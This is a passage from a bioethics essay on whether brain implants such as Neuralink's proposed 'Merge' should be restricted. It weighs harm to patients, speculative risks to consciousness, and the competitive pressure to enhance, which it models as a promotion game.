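Patients have the most to lose from strict rules. Gordon and Seth expect that separating medical uses from enhancement will be very difficult, and that someone offered relief from paralysis may find worries about everyone thinking alike irrelevant and obstructive. Bublitz and colleagues exempt medical devices from their moratorium and say it shouldn't unduly hold back research. This answers much of the objection, but patients could still suffer indirectly. Neuralink has raised more than $1 billion while promising implants for the general population,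 and investors might put less into treatments if that larger market were closed. Europe's rules for external stimulators also cover research devices, which has angered neuroscientists.

Another objection is that a ban based on speculation would forbid too much. If the mere possibility of an undetectable loss of consciousness justified a ban, regulators could also ban antidepressants or hearing aids, since nobody can prove that these don't diminish experience. Levy raises a similar objection to Agar's wager.

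This is a strong objection to banning every brain implant, but a weaker one to restricting the replacement of healthy tissue. Several well-developed theories of consciousness imply that replacing enough of the cortex with ordinary chips would end experience, and none implies that hearing aids would. The loss might also be permanent, whereas a patient can usually stop taking a drug. Bublitz and colleagues add that uncertainty is itself a reason for caution, because people can't make an informed choice about a device whose effects nobody understands.

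Their moratorium would be a poor way to deal with the risk to consciousness, however. It is supposed to end once researchers know enough about the effects of implants, which may take years. If regulators waited for proof that chips support experience, it might never end, because no proposed test can provide that proof. Adults who had heard the arguments and still wanted Merge could fairly complain that a temporary measure had become a permanent ban. Disclosure, counselling and a requirement to keep living tissue where possible would not depend on such proof.

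Schneider worries that people would feel pressure to enhance themselves to keep up at work or college, and that enhancement for a few would create an intellectual gulf between them and everyone else. She insists that enhancement should be "truly optional". However, an employer who never mentioned implants could still make them hard to refuse by promoting the people who did the best work.

Suppose two equally good colleagues want the same promotion, which is worth 10 to either of them, and each counts the risks of an implant as a loss of 3. If neither has an implant, each has an even chance of promotion, worth 5. If only one has an implant, she wins the promotion and gets 7 after subtracting the risk, while her colleague gets nothing. If both have implants, their chances are even again, but each has taken the risk, so the result is worth only 2 to each. Each is therefore better off with an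 implant whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither had one.

A rule that applied to both colleagues would leave each of them 3 better off than if both had implants. Bublitz et al. make this argument by comparison with doping in sport, where athletes may accept damage to their health because their rivals do. They conclude that regulators have to step in when competition limits people's choices like this. The fear of falling behind is therefore also a good reason for shared rules, even though it seems to count against precaution.

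The example assumes that implants affect only who gets the promotion. If an implant also improved each colleague's life by more than 3, both would be better off with implants than under the rule. The rule also has to cover the people they compete with, which is difficult when rivals live in different countries and the only global agreement is voluntary.

Rules about implants would not restrain AI, the competitor that worries Musk and Altman. If everyone agreed to refuse Merge, no one would have to compete with people who had used it, but they could all still lose their jobs to machines. Merge's customers might not keep those jobs for long either, if they became the bottleneck that Yampolskiy describes.
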